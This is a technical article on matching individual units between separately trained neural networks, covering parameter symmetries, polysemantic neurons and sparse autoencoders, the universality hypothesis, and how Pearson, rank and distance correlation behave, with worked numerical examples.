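# Distance correlation and other measures for matching units between neural networks

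## What it means for two units to correspond

Unit matching is the search for parts of one neural network that correspond to parts of another. A unit is any single number that a network computes in going from input to output, such as the output of one neuron or of one channel in an image network. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, record each unit's responses, and score pairs of units by how closely their responses are related. The score can be an ordinary correlation or a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships, such as distance correlation. Much of this work belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

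In the standard case, two networks of the same design learn from the same data and differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. These networks tend to perform almost equally well. The four image classifiers that Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained for *Convergent Learning* (2015) had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Finding out whether equally accurate networks also work the same way requires examining their internals.

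### Activation vectors

Suppose networks A and B both process the same 10,000 photographs. Each unit produces one number per photograph, and the list of those 10,000 numbers is the unit's activation vector. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) puts a layer's vectors in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, so comparing two units means comparing two columns. Each row must represent the same photograph in both networks' matrices, but the number of columns may differ.

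Some units produce more than one number per input. A channel in a convolutional network has a value at each position in the image, and a unit in a language model has a value for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers then treat each position or token as a separate entry.

### Why counterparts take a search

It would be convenient to compare unit 17 in A with unit 17 in B and be done. The arithmetic of a layer rules this out. A network with one hidden layer computes

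$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{a}_j\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant called its bias, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds the outgoing weights. The unit's activation is $\sigma(\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b_j)$. Because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, swapping units 17 and 212, each with all its weights, doesn't change what the network computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out this invariance in full. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ such orderings for a layer of $d$ units. For 512 units, that number has 1,167 digits. Because the starting weights are random, no ordering is more likely than another,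 so a detector at position 17 in A can be at any position in B.

The size of a unit's activations is also arbitrary for some activation functions. ReLU, the most common one, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so tripling its input triples its output. If you multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, the network still computes the same function, but the unit's activation vector is three times as large. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists which activation functions allow which changes. Tanh, an S-shaped function, doesn't allow rescaling, but you can flip a unit's sign if you also flip the signs of its outgoing weights. GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2, allows neither change exactly, so the units can only be reordered.

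These symmetries connect networks that compute exactly the same function. Under known conditions, any two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only by reordering and sign flips, but ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries. Two networks trained from different seeds don't compute quite the same function, so no theorem guarantees that unit 17 in A has a counterpart in B. We therefore have to score it against every candidate and see how good the best match is. For two layers of 512 units, that makes 262,144 pairs. It is reasonable to start with units at similar depth because, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a component's index within its layer is arbitrary but the layer itself is not.

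### Neurons, features and latents

Not every coordinate inside a network is worth matching. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, usually because an activation function acts on each of them separately. The architecture does not single out the coordinates of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a language model's input. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, the coordinates change completely but the model's outputs stay the same, so a single embedding coordinate has no correct counterpart in another network.

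The glossary in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) defines a feature as a scalar function of the input. The interesting features respond to a property that people can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A single neuron may represent a feature, but in general a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they carry several features at once. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and images optimised to excite it show no trait that cats and cars share. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Each active feature then makes some others appear slightly active too, but the benefit of storing more features outweighs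 this interference when any given feature is rarely active.

Superposition is a theory about how features share space, and polysemanticity is an observation about single neurons. A neuron can be polysemantic even when no features are in superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

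*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) notes that all this makes matching harder. Suppose one neuron in network A responds to cats and cars, and one in network B responds to cats and teapots. Both networks represent cats, but only the cat photographs activate both neurons, so their score will be moderate.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to get around the problem. It is a small second network that takes a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ and rewrites them in terms of a longer list of units, its latents, few of which are active at a time. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, latent $i$ has the value

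$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

and the autoencoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ by adding up one fixed direction per latent, each weighted by $f_i$. $W_e$, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are weights and biases that it learns. Training punishes errors in the rebuilt activations and also punishes the total size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons the team extracted between 512 and 131,072 latents. The hope is that each latent stands for one feature, so that two networks with their features packed differently would still yield matching latents.

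If a sparse autoencoder latent from one network has no counterpart in another, the networks may really differ, or the difference may lie only in their autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known features, and three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real models, partly random baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders on common quality measures (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that if a concept forms a curved surface in activation space, two autoencoders can divide that surface among their latents differently and both be right.

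### The universality hypothesis

The best-known motive for matching units is the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues labelled speculative. It claims that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks" (a circuit is a group of features and the weights that join them). If this held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look up the parts of each new model. If it were mostly false, every model would need its own study, and Olah and colleagues thought interpretability would then have to settle for a few particularly important models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue that months of manual work on one model's circuits make sense only if the results carry over to other models.

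Bricken and colleagues also use matching to check whether a latent is an accident of one autoencoder's training, which is less likely when the same latent appears in two separately trained models.

Few researchers now defend the universality hypothesis without qualification. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) calls it unlikely to hold in a strict sense and re-examines a weaker version, in which only networks made robust to adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool them) are similar. Some of its measures show less similarity than earlier work had reported. The conclusion can also depend on the method of comparison. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, had learned entirely different circuits for it, which looked like a clear counterexample. *On the geometry and topology of representations*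 (2025) compares the shapes that the neurons' responses form as a group, finds them equivalent, and concludes that universality may hold in this case after all.

It is better to ask how much two units correspond than whether they do. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores each dimension of a model's representation against 162 trained vision models. Trained models average 0.196 on its universality scale, compared with 0.030 for random noise, so they share structure well above chance. The amount shared varies widely between dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.112.

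### Four senses of "the same unit"

A claim that two units match can mean several things. For example, a unit in network A might output −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on five inputs. A real comparison would need far more inputs, but five are enough to show the shapes of possible relationships between units.

| Sense | A unit in B that qualifies | Scores that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional activations | −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 | Pearson correlation |
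| Activations related by a monotone curve | −8, −1, 0, 1, 8 | rank correlations |
| Any statistical dependence | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | distance correlation, mutual information, kernel measures |
| Same causal role | activations cannot settle it | none |

The symmetries of a ReLU layer would produce proportional activations. If B were A with its units shuffled and rescaled, every unit would have a partner whose activation vector was a fixed multiple of its own. Pearson correlation, the usual linear score, is 1 for such a pair. It also ignores constant offsets, so in practice two units count as proportional if their activations lie on a straight line when plotted against each other.

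A monotone relation preserves the order of the inputs but can change the spacing between activations. In the table, the second unit's activation is the cube of the first's. The inputs have the same order for both units, so their rank correlation is 1, but their Pearson correlation is 0.94. This difference may not matter to someone who wants to know what a unit detects. But the next layer computes weighted sums of the raw values, so the cubed signal is not interchangeable with the original.

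Two units are dependent if knowing one's value tells you something about the other's. The unit with activations 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 squares the first unit's value, discarding its sign, as an edge detector might if it responded equally to light-on-dark and dark-on-light edges. The Pearson and rank correlations between these two units are both exactly 0, even though the first determines the second. Dependence is the loosest of the relations, and every proportional or monotone pair satisfies it unless a unit never varies. It is probably too loose to define "the same unit" by itself, because two units given the same photographs will rarely be fully independent, so the definition also has to consider how strong the dependence is.

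A unit's causal role is its effect on the rest of the network. No score computed from activation vectors can measure this effect, because the outgoing weights $\mathbf{a}_j$ do not appear in the formula for the unit's activation. Setting them all to zero removes the unit's effect but leaves its activation vector, and every score computed from it, unchanged.

In trained networks, latents with similar activations can have very different output weights. Bricken and colleagues matched latents from two one-layer language models by activation, then compared their logit weights, which approximate how much a latent raises or lowers each possible next token. A latent for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Another pair, which fires on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation correlation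 of 0.98 and a negative logit-weight correlation. Both latents in that pair strongly promote the full stop that comes next, but they disagree on thousands of tokens that neither affects much. When the team weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually followed, most pairs still matched well, and they judged activation correlation a good proxy for shared effects. They studied one-layer models, where a latent acts on the output almost directly. In a deep network, its effect passes through later layers that may use it differently.

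How strongly two units correlate also depends on the choice of inputs. Olah and colleagues warn that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly and still be importantly different features. No statistic can separate them on photographs where fur nearly always appears with a dog, but adding pictures of fur coats might make it possible.

To test whether units play the same causal role, researchers have to intervene on them or compare whole circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* did this for language models that compare numbers. The models behave alike on the task, but within the Qwen family a few attention heads carry the relevant signal, while in other families the information emerges earlier and is spread over many components. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* found more in common between vision models, where a few hundred features shared by a pair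 of models were enough to reach 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both.

### Single units and whole layers

Everything so far compares one column of A's matrix with one column of B's. Many studies instead compare the entire matrices and report one number for the pair of layers. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams cites a review that documented well over 30 such methods, and cautions that the scores matter only to the extent that they point toward computational mechanisms.

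A layer score can be perfect when the unit scores are not, because most layer measures are designed to be unaffected by some ways of mixing the units. Klabunde and colleagues classify the measures by which changes leave the score the same: reordering the columns, rotating the whole space, or applying any invertible linear map. Suppose a layer in A has two units that are uncorrelated and vary equally, and B's two units are their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. B's layer is then A's layer rotated by 45 degrees and mirrored, so a measure unaffected by rotations and reflections gives the two layers a perfect score. But no unit in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit in B, and a researcher who had worked out what one of A's units detects would find no unit in B to which that explanation applied.

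## Scoring a pair of units with linear or rank correlation

The usual score for a pair of units is the Pearson correlation. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the activations of a unit in network A over $n$ inputs, and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are those of a unit in network B over the same inputs, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the units' mean activations. An input adds to the top sum when both units are above their means or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. You get the same number if you standardise each activation vector (subtract its mean, then divide by its standard deviation) and average the products of the standardised values.

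Standardising removes a unit's mean and spread, so $r$ doesn't change when a constant is added to the unit's activations or when they are multiplied by a positive number. Ignoring scale suits ReLU units, because the overall size of their activations is arbitrary. A unit that gives the same output on every input has a standard deviation of zero, which leaves its correlations undefined, so latents that never activate on the sample must be removed before matching.

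### What the significance tests assume

The Pearson correlation coefficient describes how close the points lie to a straight line, and it is defined for any two variables with finite, nonzero variance. Textbooks often list normally distributed data among its assumptions, but only the standard significance tests assume this.

Significance tests for correlation are of little use for matching units. The usual test computes $t = r\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-r^2)}$ for a correlation $r$ over $n$ samples and treats values beyond about ±2 as significant. Gurnee and colleagues correlated GPT-2 neurons over 100 million tokens, and at that sample size a correlation of 0.0002 would count as significant.

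The test also counts every token as an independent observation. One kind of neuron in the study responds to medical text, so it tends to stay active through a whole passage. The study used 100 million tokens in contexts of 512, or about 195,000 contexts, and the effective sample size for a neuron like this is closer to the number of contexts. Resampling whole documents instead of tokens would give a more realistic error bar on $r$. The normality assumption also fails, mostly for the units of interest. Neurons with a close counterpart had strongly skewed and heavy-tailed inputs to their activation function, while the inputs for other neurons were roughly normal.

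Shuffling the data can understate chance correlations when samples aren't independent. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used Pearson correlation to compare sparse autoencoder latents with known physical quantities, in networks trained to solve differential equations. They shuffled each quantity's values 500 times to see how high the best correlation would get by chance, and the real scores were all more than 10 standard deviations above the shuffled average. But these quantities vary smoothly over space and time, and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Two unrelated smooth patterns can easily correlate by chance, so the shuffled scores are probably too low.

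### What a curve costs

Suppose a unit in A has activations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five inputs, and a unit in B outputs 10 raised to the power of the A unit's activation on each input. The B unit's mean activation is 22,222.

| A's unit, $x$ | B's unit, $y$ | Product of deviations from the means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44,424 |
| 2 | 100 | 22,122 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 10,000 | −12,222 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 155,556 |

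The products add up to 209,880, and the denominator is about 276,259, so $r$ is about 0.76. Although the relation is perfectly regular, the fourth input lowers the sum because its product is negative: A's value of 4 is above A's mean, while B's value of 10,000 is below B's mean.

A drop from 1 to 0.76 is modest for such an extreme curve, and someone looking for the best partner of A's unit would probably still find this one. Gentler curves lower the correlation less. The cubed unit scored 0.94, and a variable normally distributed around zero has a correlation of 0.86 with its own ReLU. But the drop depends on the range of $x$. When $x$ runs from 1 to 100, the same power-of-ten relation gives a Pearson correlation of only 0.19.

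### Spearman and Kendall

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each activation with its rank within its own unit (1 for the lowest, $n$ for the highest) and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the full formula. In the power-of-ten example, both units have ranks 1 to 5, so the score is exactly 1. Any strictly increasing transformation of either unit preserves its ranks and therefore the score.

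GELU is not monotonic. It dips to about −0.17 for inputs near −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative, so a neuron's values can have different ranks before and after GELU.

Kendall's rank correlation works on pairs of inputs. A pair is concordant if the input that gives the higher activation in one unit also gives the higher activation in the other, and discordant if the order is reversed. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

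$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

If one unit outputs 1, 2, 3 on three inputs and the other outputs 1, 3, 2, two pairs of inputs are concordant and one is discordant, so Kendall's score is 1/3, while Spearman's is 1/2. Kendall scores are usually lower than Spearman scores, which matters when reusing a threshold from an experiment that used the other measure. For normally distributed data, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Spearman score of about 0.48 and a Kendall score of about 0.33.

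### Ties at zero

These definitions assume that no two activations are equal. But ReLU neurons and sparse autoencoder latents are exactly zero on many inputs, so those inputs can't be ranked against each other.

For Spearman, the standard remedy is to give tied values the average of the ranks they occupy. Activations of 0, 0, 0, 2 and 5 get the ranks 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The Pearson formula then applies to these ranks as usual, but the popular shortcut based on squared rank differences gives wrong answers. For Kendall, a pair of inputs tied in either unit is neither concordant nor discordant. The version called tau-b adjusts the denominator to match:

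$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_A)(n_0-n_B)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of pairs of inputs, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each unit.

It's easy to mishandle tied zeros when computing Spearman correlation in code. If a program sorts the activations and uses each one's position in the sorted list as its rank, a stable sort ranks the zeros in dataset order. Inputs on which both units are zero then get similar ranks for both units. As a result, two independent latents that are each zero on 90% of inputs would have a Spearman score of about 0.66.

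*Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits on Spearman's score without a tie correction. If the two units are zero on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the inputs, and their positive values are all distinct, the highest possible score is $1-\max(p_1,p_2)^3$. The lowest possible score also moves toward zero. The table gives both limits for two units with the same share of zeros, $p$, and the ceiling for Kendall's uncorrected score, which is $1-p^2$ in a large sample.

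| Share of zeros in each unit | Highest Spearman | Lowest Spearman | Highest Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.271 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.030 | −0.0003 | 0.02 |

Average ranks and tau-b restore the maximum score to 1 when both units are zero on the same inputs, but not when one unit is active much more often than the other. If one latent is active on 10% of inputs and another on 1%, their corrected Spearman score is only 0.33 even when the rarer latent fires only on the inputs that activate the other most strongly, and in the same order. This lower maximum may be reasonable, since a latent that fires ten times as often is hardly the same detector. But a score of 0.33 can then be the maximum for one pair and a poor result for another.

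Statisticians still disagree about how far to trust the standard corrections. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) warns that they may perform poorly when ties are substantial, and *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) proposes an adjusted Kendall estimator with its own attainable bounds. Arends and colleagues recommend interpreting any score relative to its attainable range. They also treat the zeros and the positive values separately. This is useful for latents too, where one can first check how often the two are active together, then how well their activations agree on the inputs where both are active.

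### The weight of large activations

Pearson correlation averages products of standardised values, so an input on which both units are far from their means can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Suppose two units vary independently over 10,000 inputs, and one more input drives both 100 standard deviations above their means. Their Pearson correlation rises from about 0 to about 0.5. Their Spearman correlation barely changes, because the extra input only takes the top rank in each unit.

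Language models receive inputs of this sort. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a sequence, and they excluded that token from their correlations, along with padding and newlines.

Linear correlation gives large activations more weight than rank correlation does. If those activations come from one odd token, the match is an artefact. But large activations from hundreds of varied examples of a feature are the best available evidence of what the unit detects. Rank correlation discards much of this evidence, so it can miss a real match between units that are rarely active.

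*A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) shows the trade-off on real data. It matches groups of sparse autoencoder features to maps that score each patch of a tissue section for a biological identity. Pearson correlation on the active patches favoured feature groups that followed a map's hotspots, while Spearman correlation over all patches favoured groups that were active more broadly. The gap between pathology models and models of natural images fell from 0.126 with Pearson to 0.072 with Spearman. The ranking of the 11 models changed little. The Kendall correlation between the two orders was 0.82, which means that 5 of the 55 pairs of models swapped order, assuming no ties. The two scores also use different sets of patches, so the use of ranks may not explain the whole difference.

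It makes sense to compute both Pearson and Spearman correlations for any pair that matters. If Pearson is much higher than Spearman, it is worth looking at the inputs with the largest activations before trusting the match.

### Signed and absolute scores

Pearson, Spearman and Kendall scores can all be negative, so a search for a unit's best partner needs a rule for strongly negative scores such as −0.9. Gurnee and colleagues kept the sign and chose the highest positive correlation, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* followed their approach. Under this rule, a neuron whose only strong correlation is negative appears to have no counterpart.

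Ignoring negative scores is reasonable for GPT-2 because GELU neurons lack the sign-flip symmetry of tanh units. A GELU neuron that is low wherever another is high is therefore not a relabelled copy of it. In a tanh network, the same rule would discard about half of the true copies.

Patil and colleagues had another reason for taking absolute values: a latent that fires where a physical quantity is low is as informative about that quantity as one that fires where it is high. This is a fair argument if the aim is to find where a network stores some information. It is weaker if the aim is to find the same unit, because a person would describe the two latents in opposite terms. Taking absolute values also makes a high best match more likely by chance, so any baseline has to use them too.

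Between two sparse latents the choice hardly matters, because their activations are never negative. If they are active on shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the inputs, then

$$r \ge -\sqrt{\frac{q_1 q_2}{(1-q_1)(1-q_2)}}$$

If two latents are each active on 10% of inputs, their lowest possible Pearson correlation is −0.11, which they approach when they never fire together.

A score for single pairs also gives a non-negative latent only partial credit when it is compared with a quantity that can be positive or negative. The latent can follow only one side of that quantity, and a second latent may follow the other. When Patil and colleagues predicted physical quantities from two such latents instead of one, the share of variance explained rose by 0.05 to 0.15.

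### All pairs at once

The main practical reason to start with Pearson correlation is that a single matrix product gives it for every pair. Standardise each column of the two activation matrices and call the results $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{n} Z_A^{\top} Z_B$$

holds the correlation of every unit in A with every unit in B. For two layers of 512 units, this one product gives all 262,144 scores, and graphics processors are built for exactly this operation.

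Pearson correlation can be computed without holding all the activations in memory at once. The numerator equals $\sum_i x_i y_i - n\bar x\bar y$, and each sum under the square roots has the form $\sum_i x_i^2 - n\bar x^2$, so the text can be processed in batches while keeping running totals. Gurnee and colleagues stored a mean and a sum of squares for each neuron, plus one matrix with the sum of products for each pair. The largest model in their correlation experiments, GPT-2 medium, has 98,304 neurons, so this matrix has about 9.7 billion entries and takes up 39 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing both models' activations over 100 million tokens would take about 79 terabytes. (Their paper says 36 petabytes, which looks like a mistake.) The calculation needs about $2\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, or a little over five hours on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ per second. The running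 totals need high numerical precision because the last step subtracts large numbers that can be nearly equal.

Spearman correlation can be computed with the same matrix product once each unit's activations are replaced by their ranks. Patil and colleagues prefer Pearson partly because Spearman takes more computation, and they report that Spearman gave qualitatively identical results, though they don't show the figures. At their scale, with 512 latents, up to seven quantities and 4,000 points, the extra computation is trivial because each vector needs ranking only once. Ranking becomes much harder when there are too many activations to store, since an exact rank depends on every other value the unit takes. Researchers can then rank a smaller sample or sort the values into bins. Kendall correlation takes more computation than Spearman because even its fast algorithm needs a separate sort for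 each pair of units, or 262,144 sorts for two layers of 512 units.

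## Scoring a pair of units with distance correlation

Distance correlation gives a positive score to a unit paired with its square, a relation that linear and rank correlation both miss. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) presented the measure as a number between 0 and 1 that is 0 only when two variables are independent.

Distance correlation compares pairs of inputs instead of single inputs. It measures whether two photographs that produce similar activations in one unit also tend to produce similar activations in the other. They do when the second unit's activation is the square of the first's, because numbers that are close together have squares that are close together.

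### From distances to a score

Start with the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of one unit and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of the other over the same $n$ inputs. For each unit, compute the distance between its activations on every pair of inputs:

$$a_{kl} = |x_k - x_l|, \qquad b_{kl} = |y_k - y_l|$$

This gives one $n \times n$ table per unit. (For whole layers, Euclidean distances between activation patterns take the place of these differences.)

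Next, centre each table twice, by rows and by columns:

$$A_{kl} = a_{kl} - \bar a_{k\cdot} - \bar a_{\cdot l} + \bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$$

Here $\bar a_{k\cdot}$ is the mean of row $k$, $\bar a_{\cdot l}$ is the mean of column $l$, and $\bar a_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the mean of the whole table. The same formula turns $b_{kl}$ into $B_{kl}$. An input with an extreme activation is far from nearly every other input, so all the distances in its row are large. Centring removes this effect and shows which pairs are closer together or farther apart than the two inputs' typical distances would suggest. Every row and column then sums to zero. Centring is necessary because the raw distances of two dependent units can have a covariance of exactly zero.

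Multiply the two centred tables entry by entry and average the products. The result is the squared distance covariance:

$$\mathcal V_n^2(x,y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}$$

Finally, divide by the value that each unit has with itself, and take the square root:

$$\mathcal R_n(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathcal V_n^2(x,y)}{\sqrt{\mathcal V_n^2(x,x)\,\mathcal V_n^2(y,y)}}}$$

This ratio is the distance correlation. Adding a constant to a unit's activations, or multiplying them by any nonzero number, leaves it unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of ReLU units doesn't affect the score. If a unit never varies, the denominator is zero, and Székely and colleagues define the score as 0.

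### The parabola on five inputs

Take a unit with activations −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a second unit that squares them to give 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The first unit's distances run from 0 to 4. Their row means are 2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2, and the overall mean is 1.6. The entry for the first and last inputs is therefore 4 − 2 − 2 + 1.6 = 1.6. The two centred tables are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -2.4 & -0.8 & 0.4 & 1.2 & 1.6\\ -0.8 & -1.2 & 0 & 0.8 & 1.2\\ 0.4 & 0 & -0.8 & 0 & 0.4\\ 1.2 & 0.8 & 0 & -1.2 & -0.8\\ 1.6 & 1.2 & 0.4 & -0.8 & -2.4\end{pmatrix}$$

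$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -2.24 & 1.36 & 1.76 & 1.36 & -2.24\\ 1.36 & -1.04 & -0.64 & -1.04 & 1.36\\ 1.76 & -0.64 & -2.24 & -0.64 & 1.76\\ 1.36 & -1.04 & -0.64 & -1.04 & 1.36\\ -2.24 & 1.36 & 1.76 & 1.36 & -2.24\end{pmatrix}$$

The products of matching entries in $A$ and $B$ add up to 11.2. The squares of the entries add up to 30.4 for $A$ and 58.24 for $B$. The factor of 1/25 in each average cancels, so the squared distance correlation is $11.2/\sqrt{30.4 \times 58.24} = 0.266$, and the distance correlation is 0.52. The Pearson correlation is 0.

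Distance correlation has not found the parabola from five inputs, even though it may appear to have, and the theory helps explain why.

### Why zero means independence

Székely and colleagues define the population value, which is the score for the full distribution and not just a sample, through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable $X$ is $f_X(t) = E[e^{itX}]$. At each frequency $t$ it gives the average of a wave, $\cos(tX) + i\sin(tX)$, and these averages together determine the distribution of $X$ completely. The joint version is $f_{X,Y}(t,s) = E[e^{itX+isY}]$. Two variables are independent exactly when $f_{X,Y}(t,s) = f_X(t)f_Y(s)$ at every $t$ and $s$. For two single units, the squared distance covariance adds up the squared gaps between the two sides:

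$$\mathcal V^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{\pi^2}\int\!\!\int \frac{|f_{X,Y}(t,s)-f_X(t)f_Y(s)|^2}{t^2 s^2}\,dt\,ds$$

Normalising it as before gives the population distance correlation, $\mathcal R(X,Y)$.

The integrand is never negative, so the integral is 0 only if the gap is 0 at every frequency, which means $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Conversely, if they are independent, the gap is 0 at every frequency and the integral is 0. This proves the theorem about zero, which requires only that both variables have finite means.

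The gap at $(t,s)$ is the covariance between the waves $e^{itX}$ and $e^{isY}$. Pearson correlation uses a single covariance, between $X$ and $Y$, which is zero for the parabola because the left half cancels the right half. Distance covariance is zero only if every pair of waves has zero covariance.

The choice of weight, $1/(t^2s^2)$, matters too. Székely and colleagues show that if the weights had a finite total, shrinking both variables towards zero would drive the squared score towards the squared Pearson correlation. A dependent pair with a Pearson correlation of 0 could then score as close to 0 as you like, just because of the units of measurement. The weight they chose has an infinite total and makes the score independent of scale. It also explains where the distances come from, since

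$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1-\cos(tx)}{t^2}\,dt = \pi|x|$$

This identity turns the integral over waves into an expression in ordinary distances. Székely and Rizzo (2014), in *Partial distance correlation with methods for dissimilarities*, give a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal V^2(X,Y) = E|X-X'||Y-Y'| + E|X-X'|\,E|Y-Y'| - 2E|X-X'||Y-Y''|$$

where $(X',Y')$ and $(X'',Y'')$ are the two units' activations on two further inputs, drawn independently. The double-centred sample formula is the same expression with averages over the recorded inputs.

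We can also raise the distances to a power before centring them. For any power strictly between 0 and 2, it remains true that the population distance correlation is zero only when the two units are independent. This fails at a power of 2, because centring the squared distances gives $-2(x_k-\bar x)(x_l-\bar x)$ and the score becomes the absolute Pearson correlation.

The population value for the parabola can be calculated exactly. If a unit's activations are spread evenly over an interval centred on zero, its distance correlation with its own square is 0.49. The five-point score of 0.52 is close to this, but one close score is little evidence that five points are enough for a reliable estimate.

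### Inflation in small samples

The theorem that the score is zero exactly when the units are independent applies to the population. In a finite sample, the plain score is almost always positive, even for independent units, mainly because of the diagonals of the two tables. The distance from any input to itself is 0 in both units. After centring, the diagonal entries are never positive in either table, so their products are never negative, whatever the relation between the units.

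In the parabola example, the five diagonal products, which compare each input with itself, add up to 15.04, and the other 20 products add up to −3.84. The score of 0.52 is therefore positive only because of the diagonal products.

Székely and Rizzo correct for this with U-centring, which they developed on the way to partial distance correlation, a version that controls for a third variable. U-centring sets the diagonal to zero and changes the divisors. For $k \ne l$,

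$$\tilde A_{kl} = a_{kl} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j} a_{kj} - \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i} a_{il} + \frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}$$

The estimate of the squared distance covariance is then

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{k\neq l}\tilde A_{kl}\tilde B_{kl}$$

The bias-corrected estimate of squared distance covariance needs at least four inputs. It is unbiased: its average over repeated random samples equals the population value, which is 0 for independent units. The corrected score is this estimate divided by the square root of the product of each unit's corrected estimate with itself. This ratio is not exactly unbiased, but it removes the systematic inflation.

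For the parabola, counting each pair of inputs once, the products add up to −4, and the squares add up to 5.33 and 18. The corrected squared value is $-4/\sqrt{5.33\times 18} = -0.41$. A negative number has no real square root, so people usually leave the corrected estimate in squared form. The negative value means that the pairs of inputs agree less than they would on average by chance, not that the relation is negative.

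The two estimates nearly agree when there is more data. If the same two units receive 100 inputs, 20 at each of the five values, the plain squared distance correlation is still 0.266, because it depends only on the proportion of inputs at each value. The corrected one rises from −0.41 to 0.253.

The size of the inflation depends on the number of inputs $n$ and the distribution of the activations. A limit theorem of Székely and colleagues implies that the plain squared value averages about $3.2/n$ for two independent normally distributed units, which corresponds to the following scores.

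| Number of inputs | Typical plain score for independent normal units |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 |

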